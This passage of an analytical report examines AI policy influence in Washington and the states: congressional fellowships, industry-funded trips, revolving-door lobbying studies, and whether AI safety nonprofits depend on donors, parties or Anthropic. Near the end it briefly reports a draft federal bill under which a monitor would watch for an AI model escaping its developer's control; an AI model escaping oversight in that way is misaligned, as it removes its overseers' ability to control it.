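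Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that licensing would entrench a few large companies. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in the right-wing magazine The New American, reports her argument and Open Philanthropy's reply. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. He also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had their own legal entity. The separation was quite new, since The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023) describes Horizon as a year old that November.

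Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner say that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress. That seems wrong for members' own offices. The Act covers federal agencies and a few bodies that support Congress, such as the Library of Congress, while the House and Senate admit outside fellows under their own rules.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the complaint in letters to several federal agencies. He argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", and he named Moskovitz in the letters.

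Congress has not passed a licensing law or any other frontier AI law. This is only weak evidence that the fellows lack influence, because Congress has passed so little AI legislation. Horizon has grown and has support from both parties in Congress. By autumn 2025 it had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic offices, according to the Washington Examiner.

That article suggests the fellows may have influenced export controls. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The office's interest in the issue may have come before the fellow, since an office that already cares about chips and China is more likely to want a fellow who understands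 them.

Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions, has many donors across the political spectrum and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Some of its fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI and against burdensome regulation.

### Trips, boot camps and government programmes

Technology companies can reach congressional aides without placing anyone in an office. In late May 2026, the ITI Institute, an offshoot of the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, flew a dozen aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). The group included senior counsels for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to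 Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

Four days after the aides came home, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their discussion draft on preemption, which the trade group praised. Obernolte and Trahan must have written most of the 269-page draft before the trip, though the timing looks bad. The companies probably had more to gain from the negotiations that followed, in which these aides would advise their bosses on what to change.

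House rules generally let an organisation that employs lobbyists pay only for a one-day event. This may explain why the institute, rather than the trade group, sponsored the trip. Aides have to disclose such trips, so the public can find out who went.

Twelve aides spent three days each in Austin, for a total of 36 days of contact. A single fellow spends roughly 250 working days a year in an office but takes instructions from that office, whereas the Austin hosts were lobbying Congress on the subject the aides were there to learn about.

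| Route | Who chooses the people | Who pays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon, then the host | Horizon | One year, renewable once |
| AAAS fellowship in Congress | Often a partner society, then the host | Often the same society | One year |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agency and home employer | Either or both | Up to two years, extendable |
| US Tech Force | Federal government | Federal government | One to two years |
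| Austin trip | ITI Institute | ITI Institute | Three days |

The US Tech Force is the Trump administration's own attempt to bring in technical staff. Euronews (2025) reported that it aimed to recruit about 1,000 people for a pilot in spring 2026, far more than Horizon has placed. Companies' employees can take leave to train and mentor the recruits. The government chooses and pays the recruits, so no foundation is involved, but people who expect to return to a technology company may have interests of their own.

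Universities offer shorter courses, such as Stanford's boot camp on AI for Congress. In the booklet, the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), argues that lasting leadership "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". That may be good advice, but Stanford would benefit from such investment.

Former Obama and Biden officials have founded a more openly political group, the American Innovation Policy Forum. Its fellows planned to start briefing lawmakers in autumn 2026 on a centre-left approach to AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*. These fellows work for the forum, so lawmakers know whose views they are hearing.

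### The case for and against

Supporters of outside fellowships argue that the government badly lacks people who understand technology. Scott Kupor, the Trump administration's director of the Office of Personnel Management, seems to agree. "This government has starved for talent," he said at a graduation for a federal technology fellowship (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

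The nonprofit TechCongress has placed 130 technologists in Congress, and 35 of them, about 27 per cent, became permanent congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One, Connor Sandagata, now handles AI and export controls for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. An office that pays a former fellow from its own budget presumably found the work useful. Such hires can also keep the expertise a funder chose in Congress after the funding ends.

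Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called Horizon's programme a conflict of interest, in which the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes too far, because the programme takes no corporate money, whatever investments its individual donors hold. His concern about funders with an interest in the policy is harder to dismiss. Donors can shift a committee's attention even when the fellows they fund are scrupulously independent. If a committee can have an AI security specialist for free but must pay for an expert in labour law, it will probably hear more about AI security.

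Horizon's matching process could provide a fair test of how much this matters. Most of its fellows receive several offers, so some offices that wanted a fellow did not get one. A researcher could compare the bills and letters from those offices with those from offices that got a fellow. The comparison would be imperfect, since fellows probably choose the offices where they expect to achieve the most, but it would leave out offices that had no interest in AI.

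Congress could also pay for such fellows itself and choose the subjects. At Horizon's rates for ordinary fellows, a cohort of 35 would cost a little over $5 million a year in pay and benefits.

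## What do former officials add to a lobbying effort?

An advocacy group that hires a former aide gets someone who knows people in the legislature and knows how a bill gets through it. Researchers disagree about which matters more, and *From the Halls of Congress to K Street*, an article on former members of Congress and their staff, sets out both views. One is that former aides are valuable for their access, because their old colleagues take their calls and trust what they say. The other is that they are valuable for their expertise, because they understand the subject or the procedure better than anyone else their employer could hire.

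Lobbyists tend to say that government experience is valuable for the expertise it provides. *The Limits of the Revolving Door* (Dwidar and Thomas 2024) cites a 1993 survey in which about 70 per cent of lobbyists with government experience said it had taught them about the issues, and nearly 90 per cent said it had taught them how policy decisions get made. But these are self-reports, and few lobbyists would tell a researcher that clients pay them mainly for their contacts.

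Suppose the Model Safety League, the invented nonprofit from the earlier examples, hires a senator's former legislative director. The two explanations lead to different expectations about her.

| What happens next | If access is what counts | If expertise is what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Her old boss retires | She loses much of her value at once | Little changes |
| Her old boss moves to a committee that does not handle AI | She is less useful to the League | Little changes |
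| The League needs votes from the other party | She can do little | She may still get a hearing |
| The League sends her to a state legislature | She starts almost from scratch | Her knowledge of AI still applies, though less of her knowledge of procedure does |
| She has to wait a year before lobbying the Senate | The League gets little from her that year | She can still draft and advise |

### When the old boss leaves office

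Talented people tend to get jobs with powerful senators, so a simple comparison of well-connected lobbyists with other lobbyists would mix up contacts and skill. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, avoided this problem by following the same people over time. A former aide's ability and knowledge of tax or health policy don't change when her old boss leaves the Senate. If her revenue suddenly falls then, the likely reason is that her old boss can no longer vote on anything.

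Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used the reports that lobbying firms filed with Congress from 1998 to 2008. The reports covered 1,113 former aides, of whom 233 lost a contact when a senator or House member left Congress. The study compared those 233 with lobbyists whose old bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed, so an election that hurt everyone with Republican contacts in the Senate, for example, would not distort the result.

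When a senator left office, the lobbying revenue of a former aide to that senator fell by 24 per cent, or about 21 per cent when the model's logarithmic coefficient is converted exactly. Revenue had shown no clear trend beforehand, dropped within six months and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The estimated fall for former House aides was 10 per cent, but the statistical evidence for it was weak.

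At the median, the Senate effect was about $182,000 a year. The calculation credits each lobbyist with the full value of every contract she worked on, including those she shared with colleagues, so the figure is neither her salary nor her share of the firm's income.

The size of the loss depended on the old boss's committees. It was 36 per cent for former aides to senators on the Finance Committee, 31 per cent for those whose senators sat on Appropriations, and 35 per cent for former aides to House members on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Former aides to members who sat on none of the main tax and spending committees had no detectable loss.

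The headline figure may therefore not apply to AI policy. Much of the Senate's AI legislation goes through the Commerce Committee, and a Commerce member who sits on neither Finance nor Appropriations belongs to the group with no detectable effect. That group combines many committees, so a contact on Commerce may still be valuable, but the study gives no evidence that it is.

The design also can't separate friendship with a senator from detailed knowledge of him. A former aide knows what her old boss cares about and which arguments annoy him, and this knowledge, like the friendship, stops being useful for lobbying when the senator leaves office. Such knowledge could reasonably be called expertise, but the results do rule out the idea that clients pay only for general skill.

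### When a contact changes committee

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tests whether lobbyists provide expertise or access by looking at which issues they work on after a legislator changes committees. If a senator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who is a health expert should keep working on health, while one who sells access to that senator should start working on defence.

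The study covered about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign. This rough measure identified only about 40 per cent of the known pairs of former aides and old bosses. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39 per cent had donated to the relative.

When politicians changed committees, lobbyists connected to them followed them to new issues. A lobbyist and a politician who had changed committees took up an average of 0.16 new issues in common. The overlap was 17 to 77 per cent higher for connected pairs, depending on what the model controlled for. However, lobbyists followed only politicians of their own party, and specialists did so less than other lobbyists.

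Bertrand and colleagues checked whether former aides worked on the same issues as their old bosses more often than they would by chance, and found no significant difference. They suggest that some of these connections had lapsed or had never led to lobbying. A nonprofit should probably ask a former aide whom she still talks to, as well as whom she worked for.

There was also some evidence that expertise matters. About 26 per cent of the specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, compared with about 17 per cent of the non-specialists. Politicians seem more willing to cross party lines for someone who knows the subject. One theoretical explanation is that two advisers with opposite biases keep each other from exaggerating. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 per cent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the same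 party made up 59.1 per cent.

Clients in the study paid 8 to 10 per cent more for a contract if the lobbying team included someone with a relevant contact, and 3 to 5 per cent more if it included a relevant specialist. Encode paid its Washington firm an average of $30,000 a quarter, so the premium for a contact would be about $2,400 to $3,000 a quarter. That is cheap, but the nonprofit would have to share the lobbyist with other clients. Lobbyists in the study typically worked on 23 to 45 reports a year, so these small premiums added up to more than $116,000 annually.

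The comparison probably understates the value of expertise. It counts a lobbyist as a "specialist" if at least a quarter of her work, by value, was on one issue in every year she was active, which measures focus rather than knowledge. Someone who had lobbied only on farm subsidies for ten years would count, while an AI researcher who became a lobbyist and worked on a wide mix of bills might not.

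Bertrand and colleagues also found that when Congress suddenly took an interest in an issue, lobbyists with no background in the issue began working on it, but specialists didn't earn more. AI lobbying looks similar, since so many lobbyists now report some work on it. A nonprofit may therefore have trouble finding an AI specialist even if it has plenty of lobbyists to choose from.

### Friends among the staff

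Aides decide much of what reaches a member of Congress, so a lobbyist's former colleagues may matter as much as her former boss. In *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, a dissertation that includes his 2018 article on the subject, McCrain (2020) matched lobbying reports with the employment histories of congressional staff from 2000 to 2016. He counted everyone who had ever shared an office with a lobbyist and still worked in Congress during her first year of lobbying.

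A lobbyist with one standard deviation more of these ties brought in 18 per cent more revenue in that first year. McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, describes a one standard deviation increase as having 128 former colleagues in Congress instead of 70, and reports that it is associated with about $155,000 in extra revenue.

McCrain's findings are weaker evidence of cause than a senator's sudden retirement, because ties to staff don't end suddenly as a senator's power does. People with 128 former colleagues in Congress have usually worked in more offices or for longer, and they may be more sociable or better at the job. McCrain tried to account for experience, job title and other signs of ability, but the findings fit the access explanation without ruling out the other one.

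If the result is right, it helps to know how many offices a job candidate has worked in. An aide who spent six years with one House member could have fewer useful ties than one who spent two years each with a House member, a committee and a senator, even if the first aide knows more about AI.

Networks also grow when lobbyists take jobs in Congress. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted 125 lobbyists who did so in 2025, up from 77 in 2024, though fewer usually move in election years such as 2024. A nonprofit gains a contact without hiring anyone when one of its analysts takes a committee job.

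### How aides behave before they leave

An aide who expects to become a lobbyist has a reason to impress future employers while still working in government. In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2019) identified 4,520 congressional aides from 2001 to 2014 who later became lobbyists, and looked at what their congressional offices did differently.

House members who employed future lobbyists introduced more bills and scored higher on an index of how far their bills advanced, but there was no such pattern in the Senate. The extra House bills tended to be about health, the environment and domestic commerce. Health and commerce are among the subjects that interest lobbying clients most.

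Shepherd and You write that a typical increase in the number of future lobbyists in an office, about a third of one person, goes with a 20 per cent rise in the member's score. That looks like a mistake, because their model uses the logarithm of the score, with a coefficient of 0.0317 for each future lobbyist. A third of a person goes with a rise of about 1 per cent (0.34 × 0.0317 = 0.011), and a whole extra person with about 3 per cent. They seem to have multiplied 0.34 by e^0.0317, which gives 0.35, and then treated that as a rise of 0.35 points in a score that averages 1.7.

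The same mistake affects the paper's main example. The score of John Carter, a Texas Republican, fell from 2.23 to 0.17 after two future lobbyists left his office, and the paper suggests it would have stayed about the same if he had kept both. A coefficient of this size can explain almost none of that fall.

One comparison supports the explanation that aides work harder before leaving to show off their abilities. If that is the reason, the last-term gain should disappear when aides can't choose when to leave. Offices showed no such gain when the member had died, lost an election, resigned in a scandal or sought another post. In the simplest comparison, though, an aide's last term wasn't significantly more productive than her earlier ones.

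Shepherd and You also used the records of lobbyists for foreign governments, who must report each contact with Congress. From 2007 to 2010, offices with an aide who later joined a lobbying firm had more contact with such firms, mostly through staff. The pattern was less consistent for aides who became in-house lobbyists, as most of the AI safety groups' recruits do. An aide who wants to work for a nonprofit might also favour its issues or meet its staff more often, but these data don't test that.

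### Do cooling-off laws work?

In 2007 Congress tightened the rules for departing aides. Shepherd and You show that the number who became lobbyists jumped that year, and they think many left early to avoid the new limits. Some may also have wanted to avoid the tougher rules Barack Obama was promising if he became president. Either way, announcing a restriction in advance seems to have led aides to leave for lobbying sooner.

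Congressional aides can stay free to call their old offices after they leave by keeping their pay just below the threshold at which the stricter rules start. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined pay records for all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that aides did this after the law changed. Those who gave up some salary to drop below the threshold then brought in more revenue in their first year as lobbyists than former aides whom the law covered.

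The law is also hard to evaluate, because if the aides with the best prospects arrange to escape it, a comparison of covered and uncovered aides will mix the effect of the ban with the effect of being in demand. Most House policy aides fall outside the law anyway, since McCrain puts their average pay at about $52,000, far below the threshold.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that connections lose value over time, so making aides wait should make lobbying much less attractive. That is true if the old boss is about to retire, but their results suggest that a connection to a senator keeps its value for as long as the senator stays. If he has five years left, a one-year ban takes away one year of the benefit and leaves the former aide four. A two-year ban would take away twice as much, which is an argument for longer bans, though it would also give well-paid aides more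 reason to stay below the threshold.

In 2014, Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman studied congressional staff and the 2007 law. Shepherd and You cite them on the growing number of aides who become lobbyists. Whatever effect the law had, it came during a long rise in that number that had other causes, including higher pay outside Congress.

### What changes in the states

Shepherd and You count 38 states that make former politicians or officials wait before lobbying, but there is much less research on how valuable former officials are as lobbyists in state capitols. James Strickland's 2020 study of the states found that former legislators have become less valuable as lobbyists. He has also stressed that a connection is only as valuable as the position the contact currently holds, which fits the federal results.

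Former officials' contacts in a legislature become less useful as the members they know leave, and term limits make the timing roughly predictable. Nebraska's senators must step down after two consecutive terms, and Californians can serve at most 12 years in the Legislature. Utah and Tennessee have no such limits, but few of the people who served under a Speaker who left 17 years ago will still be there. If such a Speaker has useful contacts today, he probably made or renewed many of them as a lobbyist.

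Repeating the federal studies in the states would be difficult because they depend on knowing what each client paid, which the filings in Utah and Tennessee don't show exactly. New York has fuller filings and would be a better place to start. *Economists calculate true value of 'who' you know, rather than 'what'* (2012), a University of Warwick press release about the Senate study, notes that Britain had no compulsory disclosure of lobbying at the time, which made the problem worse for researchers there.

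### Do the findings apply to a nonprofit?

The revenue studies measure what clients pay, and clients can misjudge what they are getting. A company may hire a senator's former aide because its competitors have one, or because a well-known name reassures its board. Bombardini and Trebbi write in their research review, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, that researchers have not yet settled how to measure lobbying's effect on policy.

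The people in these studies also had different careers from the people AI safety groups recruit. In McCrain's data on staff who left Congress from 2011 to 2017, 20 to 28 per cent of those leaving each year went into lobbying or government relations, and about 1 per cent went to nonprofits. Some nonprofits appear in the revenue studies as clients of lobbying firms, but the main results don't separate them from companies. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues left out in-house lobbyists because their employers report what they spend, not what each lobbyist brings in.

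Some of the findings probably apply to AI safety nonprofits too, because they depend on how politicians behave and not on who is paying. Once a senator retires, he can no longer help a lobbying client, whether it is a charity or a bank. Politicians also listen mostly to lobbyists from their own party, and there is no obvious reason AI safety would be an exception, so a group with one former Democratic aide will probably need a Republican as well.

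The dollar figures don't apply to the League, because a well-connected lobbyist raises her firm's revenue by attracting clients and charging them more, and the League has no clients. It also can't afford to pay for access as a drug company might, since $182,000 is about twice what Encode paid its Washington firm over three quarters.

A single-issue group also risks losing the value of a contact when a legislator changes committees. If a senator moves from Commerce to Agriculture, a commercial lobbyist can keep using the connection by taking on farming clients. The League can't start lobbying on crop insurance, so the contact loses most of its value even though the senator is still in office. Hiring someone for one very good contact is therefore riskier for the League than for a firm, which makes subject knowledge more attractive by comparison.

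Expertise may also matter more in this field because the groups do so much of the technical work. In one theory McCrain discusses, lobbyists serve as extra staff for legislators who already agree with them, which describes the groups' part in SB 1047 well. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results fit theories based on connections better than ones based purely on expertise. But the lobbyists they studied earned the most from contacts on tax and spending committees, where a client often wants a particular favour, whereas a senator trying to define a frontier model needs help from someone with technical knowledge.

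A few studies examine policy outcomes rather than fees. Dwidar and Thomas cite work led by Frank Baumgartner that found employing a former official to be one of the most consistent predictors of lobbying success. They also cite a study that found bills more likely to pass when former members of Congress lobbied on them. But groups that can hire former officials usually have other advantages, and former members may choose bills that already look likely to pass.

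*Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying* (McKay and Lazarus 2023) examines the content of laws directly, using data on earmarks, which allocate federal money to named recipients, and on lobbying by more than 5,000 US colleges and universities. Many of these are nonprofits, which makes the study more relevant here than most. But an earmark gives one college some money and rarely has organised opponents, whereas a frontier AI bill puts duties on some of the richest companies in the world. Even a large effect on earmarks would therefore be weak evidence of a similar effect on such a bill.

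Dwidar and Thomas come closest to covering advocacy groups. Their random sample of 50 national interest groups includes 12 citizen groups, such as the Interfaith Alliance, as well as trade associations, unions and others. They collected 1,849 comments that these groups submitted on proposed federal rules from 2000 to 2016. They used plagiarism software to count how many words in each comment reappeared in the final rule, in matching phrases of at least six words. Groups with a larger share of former officials among their lobbyists had no more success than the rest.

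This is useful evidence against assuming that former officials always help, but it has limits. An agency can accept a group's argument without copying its words. The measure also covers everyone who lobbied for a group in a given year, so it may include a former senator's aide who had nothing to do with the comment. Dwidar and Thomas expected former agency staff to be especially helpful, but fewer than 7 per cent of the lobbyists had worked in an agency, so the study could test that idea only weakly. The result also concerns agency rules, while the AI safety groups have mostly worked on bills.

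Dwidar and Thomas searched for each lobbyist by hand and found that 56 per cent had worked in the federal government. The lobbyists' official disclosure forms would have identified only 23 per cent. A similar test on AI safety groups that relied on these forms alone could count many former officials as lobbyists without government experience.

For the League, all this supports paying extra for a former aide if her old boss handles AI bills and is likely to keep doing so for several years. If he is about to retire, or sits on a committee that doesn't handle AI bills, an AI specialist who has never worked in a legislature could be just as good a hire, especially if the League already pays a contract lobbyist who knows the legislature well.

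## Do these ties make the groups less independent, or only look so?

An AI safety nonprofit can depend too much on its donors, on a political party or on an AI company, and evidence of one kind of dependence is not evidence of the others. A group might follow its main donor's wishes on everything and still displease both parties and every AI company. Critics often treat the three as one charge. For example, Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in a right-wing newsletter, describes the campaign for Utah's HB 286 as leftists using Dustin Moskovitz's money to promote a bill that served Anthropic.

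### Donors

A few rich people with similar views about AI pay for much of the field, so they can largely decide which groups exist. Coefficient Giving, the most prominent of these funders, paid for Horizon's start and nearly all of CSET's early budget under its old name. It has also granted more than $12 million to the Center for AI Safety, according to Dossier. The Center for AI Policy's post-mortem attributes the group's closure partly to funders who preferred research to advocacy.

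But critics may have picked the wrong donor for Encode and the Secure AI Project, the two groups that lobbied in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. The largest recorded grants to each came from Jaan Tallinn. Dossier connects Encode to Moskovitz through the Future of Life Institute, which it says draws on a donor network "anchored by" him, but it doesn't say how much the network gave the institute or how much the institute gave Encode. Its evidence connecting the Secure AI Project to Moskovitz is Nick Beckstead's seven years at Open Philanthropy.

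Even if the critics had named the right donor, they would still have to show that the money changes what a group says. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues tested this for large US companies. They matched nonprofits that received grants from the foundations of Fortune 500 or S&P 500 companies to comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. The sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

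A drug company and a health charity sometimes comment on the same rule even when the company gives the charity no money. The study therefore tested whether each pair commented on the same rule more often in the year of a donation and the year after than in other years. It also used software to measure how similar their comments were.

| Comparison | Difference with a recent donation | Statistical strength |
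|---|---|---|
| Chance that both comment on the same rule, same pair over time | 76% higher | Significant at the 1% level |
| The same, also allowing for how active each side was that year | 46% higher | Significant at the 5% level |
| Similarity of comments, across different pairs | 4.7% of a standard deviation closer | Significant at the 1% level |
| Similarity of comments, same pair over time | 6.1% of a standard deviation closer | Significant only at the 10% level |
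| Similarity of comments, holding the topic roughly constant | 3.2% of a standard deviation closer | Significant only at the 10% level |

The 76 per cent increase is small in absolute terms, about one extra case a year for every 750 pairs, because any given company and nonprofit almost never comment on the same rule. The timing is still suggestive, because donations in the year after a comment showed no such link in the strictest model. Companies therefore don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for their comments.

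The study is much better evidence that donations affect when a nonprofit speaks than that they change what it says. The differences in wording are small, and the two comparisons that come closest to testing for a change of mind pass only a loose statistical test.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some nonprofits may sell their comments. In one of their examples, the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". Or a company may find nonprofits that already agree with it and help them speak up. Bank of America gave the Greenlining Institute $150,000 in 2010, and a year later both objected to a mortgage rule that they thought would require large down payments. A group that wants poor families to own homes would probably have opposed a 20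 per cent down payment without the bank's money.

The second explanation seems to fit the AI safety groups better. Encode was already sponsoring SB 1047 in 2024, the year before Tallinn's $516,000 grant, although he also gave the group $50,000 in 2024. The Secure AI Project is too new for a before-and-after comparison, but Beckstead worked on AI risk for years before founding it, so donors probably didn't have to change his mind.

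Funding a group that already agrees with the funder can still mislead lawmakers. *Hall of Mirrors* also finds that agencies' explanations of their final rules were closer to a company's comment when a nonprofit the company had recently funded also commented. Officials who don't know about the funding may treat the two comments as independent. A Nebraska senator who heard from both Encode and the Secure AI Project in 2026 could have made the same mistake, since each group had received more than $500,000 from Tallinn in 2025.

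The comparison with companies has limits. The grants in the study came from corporate foundations and went to 501(c)(3) charities, many of which had other work. Encode and the Secure AI Project are 501(c)(4)s that openly exist to influence AI policy. The study also covers written comments to federal agencies, not conversations with state legislators. And a soft drinks company has a financial interest in the outcome, whereas a philanthropist may not. That last difference is smaller for AI, because both Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

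### Party

The Washington Examiner argues that Encode belongs to the left, based on Encode's donors and its staff's earlier jobs. It reports that Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, interned for Cori Bush, then a Democratic congresswoman from Missouri, and that several employees had worked for Democrats or left-of-centre groups. It also found that Encode had removed a blog post criticising Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Groups do take down old posts unrelated to their current work, but the deletion is awkward because Encode would also have had a reason to remove this one before asking Republicans for votes.

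Encode says it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The newspaper acknowledges that it promotes politicians from both, including Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

Having Republicans sponsor their bills is weaker evidence of the groups' neutrality than it might seem. Any bill in Utah or Nebraska needs Republican support to pass, so even a thoroughly partisan group would look for Republican sponsors. Encode's $10,000 for Doug Fiefia's campaign also did little harm to Democrats, since Donald Trump won Utah by about 20 points.

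The groups' record in Democratic states is more persuasive evidence of their independence from the party. In California they sponsored a bill that Gavin Newsom, one of the country's best-known Democrats, vetoed in the middle of a presidential campaign, and they sponsored another a few months later. A group that put the party's interests first would probably have avoided creating such an awkward situation for him.

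Some conservatives also supported the Utah bill, HB 286, for reasons of their own. Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended it in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). He pointed out that the bill created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue. He also argued that multinational companies would otherwise follow European and Chinese rules, which could leave Americans living under standards written by people who don't share their free speech traditions. Seven weeks later, the Examiner published its report on the groups' links to the left.

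That report quotes Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits. He wrote in 2021 that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with a conservative organisation taking liberal money, but that readers should be sceptical if the organisation moves left as the money arrives. This test is sensible, and *Hall of Mirrors* applies much the same one to companies. The report gives no sign that Fiefia, Tanya Storer or Jason Zachary thought differently about AI before the groups hired lobbyists in their states.

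The groups' polls don't help settle whether these ties make them less independent. The groups paid for the Utah poll to promote their own bill, and a partisan group would have been just as pleased to publish the result. The equal support among Republicans and Democrats shows at most that the idea, as the pollster described it, appealed to both parties. A poll that also included the White House's objections, or that an opponent helped write, would be more useful.

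Staff histories are a poor guide to an organisation's loyalties. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. By the Washington Examiner's method, all three companies would look like parts of the Democratic Party. Yet Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May 2026. Companies and advocacy groups both hire people who know how government works, and many Democrats were out of work in 2025.

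The known donors and staff of Encode and the Secure AI Project lean left, but the two groups' bills have so far not followed either party's line. ARI and the AI Policy Network have hired more Republicans, so the charge of leaning left fits them less well.

### Anthropic

Regulatory capture means a company bending regulation to its own advantage, for instance by getting rules that are harder for its competitors to meet. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 and blamed the company for much of the push for state AI laws. Dossier extends the charge to the nonprofits, saying that the Utah bill's design "served Anthropic's competitive and regulatory interests".

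The financial ties are real. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. If state laws made Anthropic more valuable, the largest known donor to both Encode and the Secure AI Project would become richer. ARI has a more direct tie. Its president, Brad Carson, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, the former Utah congressman who lobbies for the AI Policy Network. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. The money was for election work, not for ARI, but Carson would still have an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

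SB 53 is the best example of agreement. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, saying it preferred federal rules but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

The order of events doesn't suggest that Anthropic was directing the nonprofits. The three sponsors had publicly backed SB 53 since at least July, when it still required annual outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it only after legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047. It asked for amendments and then said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both times, the nonprofits asked for more than Anthropic was ready to support.

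Dossier's argument about competition also has a problem. It criticizes HB 286 for applying only to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but Anthropic is one of them, and the start-ups that regulatory capture usually hurts would have been exempt. The bill could still have helped Anthropic a little, because a company that already publishes safety plans has less to change than a competitor that doesn't, and a legal requirement would stop the competitor from saving money by skipping them. One would expect the same benefit from any law that makes a careful company's practice mandatory.

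Anthropic and the groups also opposed broad federal preemption. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, with independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

Four months later, on 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, as Wilkins (2026) describes it in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, an independent monitor would watch for three dangers: a biological weapon, a very large cyberattack, and a model that escaped its developer's control. The danger would have to threaten death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The monitor would have 72 hours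 to report it to the Commerce Department, which would decide whether to take the evidence to a federal judge, the only one who could block the model.

Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was among the critics. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) said the company "found itself on the defensive". Anthropic then said it would rewrite part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

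Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a small number of offices and left out some things the company would eventually like to see. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply at length, was not satisfied. He argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

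"Safety advocates" is a broad label, so public statements by Encode, the Secure AI Project and ARI would be better evidence about the groups than their allies' anger. But the draft conflicts with what some of them have worked for. Encode runs a coalition against federal preemption and helped pass the Illinois law, whose audit requirement goes further than anything Anthropic had to accept in California.

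The groups look like Anthropic's allies on some bills, but not like its agents. The shared donors could still influence them in ways that nobody outside would notice. For example, a group might decide not to criticise Anthropic because the group's largest donor owns part of the company.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, has used subpoenas to try to find out who funds these groups. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August 2025 the company served one on Encode and another on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The subpoenas were part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed an amicus brief, a kind of outside advice to the court, supporting some of Musk's arguments. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*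 (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

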